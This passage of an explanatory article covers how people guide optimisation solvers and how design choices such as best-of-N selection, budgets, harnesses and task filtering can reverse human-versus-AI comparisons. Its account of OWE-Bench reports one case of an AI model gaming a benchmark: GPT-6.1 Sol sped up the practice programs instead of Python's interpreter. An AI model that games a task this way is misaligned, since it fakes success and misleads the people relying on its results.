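Working alone, the solver needed an average of 61 minutes in Delivery and 79 minutes in Crossing to match ten minutes of guided search. Guidance therefore saved time, but in Delivery the solver usually did better alone when given two and a half hours.

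On some other problems, extra computing time was a poorer substitute for human guidance. A simpler solver planned delivery rounds that had to meet customer time windows with as few vehicles as possible. After 90 minutes of preparation and 90 minutes of guidance, its plans needed 11.88 vehicles on average, compared with 12.06 after 20 hours alone. The best known solutions needed 11.5. When packing 49 to 97 rectangles into a strip, users took about 15 minutes to improve on two hours of unaided computation by 1% of the optimal height. Knowing the target score may have helped them. In a simplified protein-folding problem, however, users found it difficult to guide the solver at all.

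People could see a badly packed corner and have the solver work only on that, much as the engineer in the chip-making game narrowed the ranges before an algorithm took over. But these experiments are over 15 years old, and solvers have improved. The program from Just Passing Through ran for one second per route on a 2020 laptop and found the optimal tour for 1,058 of the 1,107 Amazon routes. A user's guidance can't shorten those tours, but it might still help with packing or Delivery, which that result doesn't cover. To find out, researchers would have to run a current solver for the same time with and without a user.

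Freezing part of a plan remains useful when the objective leaves something out. The driver who knows about the school can fix it as the last stop and let the solver arrange the others, without translating parking rules into terms the software can use. Klau and colleagues also used their system to schedule a car factory's paint shop, where using less solvent conflicts with spreading out the cars that are hard to assemble. The user could see what was possible before deciding how much of one goal to give up for the other.

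### Can people check an optimal plan?

People have to understand a plan before correcting it. Many problems have several optimal solutions, and some are easier to follow than others. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed 73 people pairs of equally good ways to pack seven to nine items into four to six bins, and asked which was easier to understand.

People tended to prefer solutions that resembled those of a simple greedy rule, which fills the largest bin first and always adds the largest item that fits. They also preferred bins with simple contents, such as a few items that nearly fill the space, and displays sorted by size. When two solutions were equal in these respects, people chose the one on the right about 45% of the time. That fell to about 36% if the right-hand solution's display was less orderly by a typical amount, about 37% if it departed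 from the greedy rule by a typical amount, and about 39% if its bins were more complicated.

These effects are modest, together explaining about 8% of the variation in choices. A company could still use them with little downside, because sorting the display leaves the plan unchanged, and a solver that finds several optimal plans could return the one closest to the greedy rule.

The experiment measured what people preferred, not whether they could find a mistake. The participants were not professional packers, and the problems were small. A better test would hide an error in some plans, such as stacking an item that must not be stacked, and count how often people notice it. People can't realistically check that no better plan exists, so their time is better spent looking for facts that the model has left out.

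### Missing knowledge or a mistake?

When someone overrides a plan, the software's score cannot settle who is right, because the software's plan will nearly always score better. Asking for the person's reason, adding it to the model and running the solver again is more informative. If a driver mentions a parking rule outside a school and the solver then returns the driver's route, the rule explains the disagreement, and anyone can check the sign there. If the solver still returns its old route, the driver may have another reason or may be wrong.

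Experienced people cannot always explain what they know, but a company can still test their overrides by letting a random selection take effect and measuring the real result, as the car-parts retailer did. For delivery routes, the company would time the whole working day, including parking and searching for packages, and count failed deliveries.

The average from such a trial can be misleading if the overrides are of different kinds. The retailer would have lost money by banning all of them, at least on its growing products. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested selective blocking of price changes that staff proposed for 32,000 products in 12 countries. They used an algorithm to predict which changes would do worst and randomly blocked some of those. This improved results on average, but the trial provides little evidence about the changes that the algorithm expected to succeed.

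The pattern of overrides can also suggest that people are making a mistake. Vorotyntseva and Honhon had people choose products for a simulated shop and told them how popular each one was, so they had no private knowledge to contribute. With seven products available, people offered too many when the best number was two and too few when it was six. They also tended to stay close to the selection they were first shown. If merchants' overrides depend on the length of the list or on the default, they probably reflect the same bias.

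Some overrides help the area a person manages without improving the plan as a whole. In 2026, managers in Amazon's warehouses repeatedly overrode software that moves workers between areas. They said that it missed what was happening on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* adds that managers particularly distrusted recommendations that might leave their own area short of staff. A manager can be right that losing two workers will slow one area, even if the move would help the building as a whole ship more. Amazon plans to enforce the software's decisions more strictly, but it may also block overrides that correct the software's mistakes unless it first measures the whole building's output with and without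 overrides.

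## Which choices in the design of a comparison can reverse its result?

Researchers who compare people with computers choose what to measure, whose results count, how much time or money each side gets, what tools and memory each side has, and which instances both sides face. Some of these choices can change the winner even when neither side's skill changes and every program works as intended. A faulty rival program can also reverse a result, as in Quantum Moves.

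### The best of a hundred players

Suppose 100 people each draw a tour of the same map, and their optimality gaps follow a normal distribution with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A program whose tour has a gap of 5% beats about 95% of the players. But the best of 100 values from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average, so the best player's gap is around 10 − 2.5 × 3 = 2.5%. Someone could truthfully report that the program beat nearly every player or, by counting only the best player's tour, that the players beat the program.

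| Number of players | Expected gap of the best player |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

With ten players, the program would slightly outperform the best of them. The formula fails for much larger groups because it predicts a gap below zero, which is impossible.

If the program also gets 100 attempts, and its gap averages 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across runs, its best run has a gap of about 5 − 2.5 × 1 = 2.5%, which ties with the best player.

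The winner on one map may also do much worse on the next. If lasting skill accounts for a quarter of the variance in players' gaps and luck for the rest, the player with the 2.5% gap should keep only a quarter of their 7.5-point advantage over the average player. Their expected gap on a new map is then about 8.1%, so they would probably lose to the program.

The choice of which people to count has just as large an effect in real data. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares people and AI agents on 20 unfamiliar games. People's best scores averaged 84.3 when the researchers counted only the top player, 75.1 for the top five and 43.6 for all eligible participants. An agent that scored 60 would be well above the average for all participants but well below the averages for the top player and the top five.

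Researchers sometimes have a good reason not to use the average. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people online and found that poor results often reflected a lack of effort. It collected 20 attempts at each problem and used the 80th-percentile score to represent an average engaged person. In the tour example, using the 80th percentile would make the human gap 7.5% instead of 10%. This method discounts people who tried hard and failed as well as those who were careless. Possibly no single person did that well on every problem.

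Counting a system's best attempt instead of its average also affects comparisons between AI systems. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, and each model tried each task eight times. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 41.6%. But Opus's best attempts at each task averaged 58.4%, above Fable's 54.6%. Picking out the best attempt requires the final scores, which a user would not have. Choosing by scores on the practice cases gave only about half of the gain.

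### When improvement curves cross

Suppose a program scores 60 points after an hour and gains 2 points each time its working time doubles. A person scores only 40 after an hour but gains 8 points per doubling.

| Hours | Program | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 62 | 48 |
| 4 | 64 | 56 |
| 8 | 66 | 64 |
| 16 | 68 | 72 |
| 32 | 70 | 80 |

The curves cross at about 10 hours, so an eight-hour contest and a 16-hour contest have different winners.

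The crossing point moves if the budget is set in money. If the person costs $100 an hour and the program $10, then $1,000 buys 10 hours of the person's time and 100 of the program's, and the program now leads by 73 points to 67. They draw level at about $2,200, after 22 hours of the person's work and about 217 of the program's. According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls this kind of crossing point the expenditure horizon. The AI system is the better buy below it and the person above it.

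METR found in RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine learning research tasks, that the best agents then available did better than human experts when both had little time, but worse when both had much more. Those agents are now long out of date. The experts could use language models, as *WeirdML time horizons* notes, so the comparison was between agents working alone and people with AI help.

The ranking of more recent models also changes with the time limit. Cole and colleagues ran six models with limits ranging from 1/128 of the full allowance to all of it, where the full allowance was 4 to 18 hours. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth. They were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. Astra did better for the same amount of text processed, but its full-length runs cost $235 each at list prices, compared with $105 for Fable's.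 Either model can therefore come out ahead, depending on the time limit and on whether the budget is measured in time, text or money.

A time limit can affect a contestant's score even if the contestant never reaches it. On the aircraft task, Opus scored 14.3 points higher when the researchers told it that it had eight hours instead of four, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Opus had paced its work to the limit it was given. People may do the same, which would make their results under one limit a poor predictor of their results under another.

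The result can also depend on when the clock starts. When Liu and colleagues compared people's progress in AtCoder contests with that of agents, they started each person's clock at the first submission, so they didn't count any time spent thinking or programming before it. Equal hours also don't guarantee equal computation, as with OpenAI's system in the AtCoder finals.

More time does not always favour people. *TasteVal* (2026) compares models with human experts on research tasks that require graphics processors. It reports no clear evidence that more processor time would have put the experts ahead. On four of the tasks, its charts compare the best human attempt with the median of six runs by each model, which favours the humans.

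### One model scores 63% and 99.9%

In March 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of AI, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, then finish a series of levels in as few actions as possible.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They came for 90-minute sessions and had one attempt at each game. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If their number is even, it is the higher of the two middle values. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a model's score for a level it completes is

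(human baseline / model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15. A model that takes 20 actions when the baseline is 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a total of 100% requires a model to finish every game with roughly the efficiency of the median human or better.

The baseline was originally the second-best player. Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 80 actions, and a model takes 40. The model would score 39% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. In practice, the new baseline and a higher maximum per level together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

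Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score.

The software around a model, called a harness, had a much larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, it scored 96.7% with the adapter.

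In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports standard scores for three other models. The table's last column gives each model's highest published score, counting scores on ARC Prize's results page.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

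Claude Fable 5.2 leads in one column and GPT-6.2 Astra in the other. The comparison with people also changes. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average, but its standard score of 62.7% is well below human efficiency.

Mixing the two harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9%, scored with the adapter, to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, scored with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history greatly raised Sol's score. Progress was still very fast, as GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% and Opus 4.7 only 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with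 ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026.

The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models under identical conditions. A third harness let Astra write and run its own programs, such as a maze solver. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, since the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

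### Tasks chosen because one side can do them

ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. It revised or dropped games that proved too hard. On the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All 10 people who played the easiest game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved one of the hardest.

Filtering tasks by whether one contestant solved them can make that contestant look better or worse than an equally good one. Suppose a person and a program each solve 50 of 100 tasks, including 25 that both solve. If the organisers keep only the tasks that the person solved, the person scores 100% and the program 50%. If they keep only the tasks that the program failed, the person scores 50% and the program 0%.

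Cole and colleagues filtered their tasks in the second way, rejecting any task on which a leading agent averaged at least two-thirds of the possible improvement over three attempts. They warn that the low scores partly result from this rule. Both filters suit their purposes, since a test needs tasks that people can do or that leave models room to improve. But neither set of scores shows how people and models compare on ordinary tasks.

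### No free lunch

A theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready (1997) covers the extreme case of dependence on instances. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains that, under this theorem, all search algorithms perform equally well when their results are averaged over every possible objective function. The theorem assumes finite sets of inputs and scores, and gives every function equal weight. It applies to algorithms that search a black-box function and never try the same input twice.

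Suppose each of three inputs scores 0 or 1, which gives 2³ = 8 possible functions, and a solver has two trials to find a 1. Whichever two inputs the solver tries, both score 0 on exactly two of the eight functions, so every solver succeeds on the other six. Using the first result to choose the second input doesn't help, because across all eight functions the score of one input is unrelated to the scores of the others.

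A solver can still do worse than this if it repeats inputs. If it picks at random without keeping track of what it has tried, its second trial repeats the first input a third of the time, and its chance of success falls from 75% to 67%. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) notes that the theorem doesn't cover algorithms that revisit inputs.

The theorem shows that no person or program is better at optimising black-box functions in general. One can outperform another only if its method suits the functions being tested. For example, the students who clicked on hidden curves did well when nearby points had similar heights, but usually failed to find a lone spike.

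No-free-lunch theorems do not make all optimisation methods equally good on real problems. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all methods have the same average performance over a set of functions. Every function in the set must be equally likely, and the set must be closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling the same scores among the inputs.

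Maps do not meet this condition. On a map of 50 cities, two tours that differ by a two-link swap share 48 links, so they usually have similar lengths. Local search depends on this similarity. If someone shuffled the lengths at random among all the tours, knowing one tour's length would tell you almost nothing about the lengths of similar tours, and local search would do no better than guessing.

Sets of functions that meet the condition are also rare. With three inputs and two possible scores, 15 of the 255 possible sets meet it. With four inputs, 31 of 65,535 do. Igel and Toussaint report that the share becomes negligible as the number of inputs grows, and that practical problems are unlikely to meet the condition. Concorde is also outside the theorem because it reads the distances between cities and does not have to learn about the map by trying tours.

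### Does a low score show a lack of ability?

A contestant may fail because it lacks an ability or because something in the test kept it from using that ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from cognitive science to this problem. Competence is roughly what someone can do under good conditions, and performance is what they actually do when other factors interfere. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the example of someone who can't read a page because their view is blocked, but who still has the ability to read.

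*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 120 people with 20 AI models on the same two-choice questions about images. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they were right 67% of the time and 13 models scored higher. When they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they were right 81% of the time and only six models scored higher. Like the changed pictures in the route and video-game experiments, the different viewing conditions affected people's results without changing the correct answers.

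Even in the better condition, people did not show their full ability. On a set of questions about small details in large images, they averaged 61%, not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. The set's creators had reported a human score of 99%. The two tests are not identical, but Kang and colleagues suggest that some details may have been too small to see on the screen. A model that scores above 61% has beaten people on that test, but this is weak evidence that it is better at searching an image.

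Scores on practice cases can overstate a model's ability and change its rank. On the tasks that allowed the comparison, Cole and colleagues found that models averaged 18 points more on practice cases than on hidden ones. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to make a version of the programming language Python run faster, but it sped up the practice programs instead of the software that runs them. If the researchers had ranked the 14 models on practice cases, Gemini 4 Argon would have moved up from eighth to fifth.

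One objection is that users may care only about performance. A delivery company wants short routes and doesn't need to know whether its planner understands maps. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a related point in its dispute with ARC Prize, arguing that a test always measures a model together with the software around it. The objection is right when the test conditions match the user's own. For a developer who will use the adapter, the score with the adapter is the relevant one.

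Competence matters more than performance when conditions change. A planner that does well only on maps like its practice maps may fail when the company using it expands to a new city. Researchers also need to separate competence from performance when they use people's results to explain how people think, because a failure caused by a small screen is little evidence of how people plan.

Comparisons can also overstate human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes anthropofabulation, the bias of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Someone who took ARC Prize's 100% to mean that a typical person solves every game would make this mistake.

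### What studies leave out about their human players

Readers often can't check any of this because reports leave out the necessary details. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduced tests of image understanding. Just over half had no human results, and another 28% gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one report gave the participants' time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The experiments themselves may still have been careful. The survey did not cover optimisation studies, but the same omissions there would prevent a reader from doing the calculations above for selection and budget.

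*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends designing a test around the differences between people and algorithms. For example, an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring, whereas people get worse. People also bring outside knowledge that they can't switch off. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, asks researchers to report how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks researchers to justify their choice of human score if it is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's score.

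The motivation of the human participants can also reverse a result. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* measures a model by the task length at which its success rate equals that of METR's human testers. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the estimate for Claude 4.5 Opus would be only 36 minutes.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

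- Is the human score from a typical player, a selected group or the best of a crowd? Did the program get as many attempts?
- Has anyone tested the rival program against a simple alternative?
- Would the winner change with a tenth of the budget or ten times as much, or if the budget counted money or trials instead of hours?
- Did both sides have the same information, memory and tools, and did the people have a reason to try hard?
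- Who chose the instances, and did they remove any because one side failed or did too well?
- Had either side practised on the instances that decided the result?
- Is the conclusion about results under these conditions or about an underlying ability?
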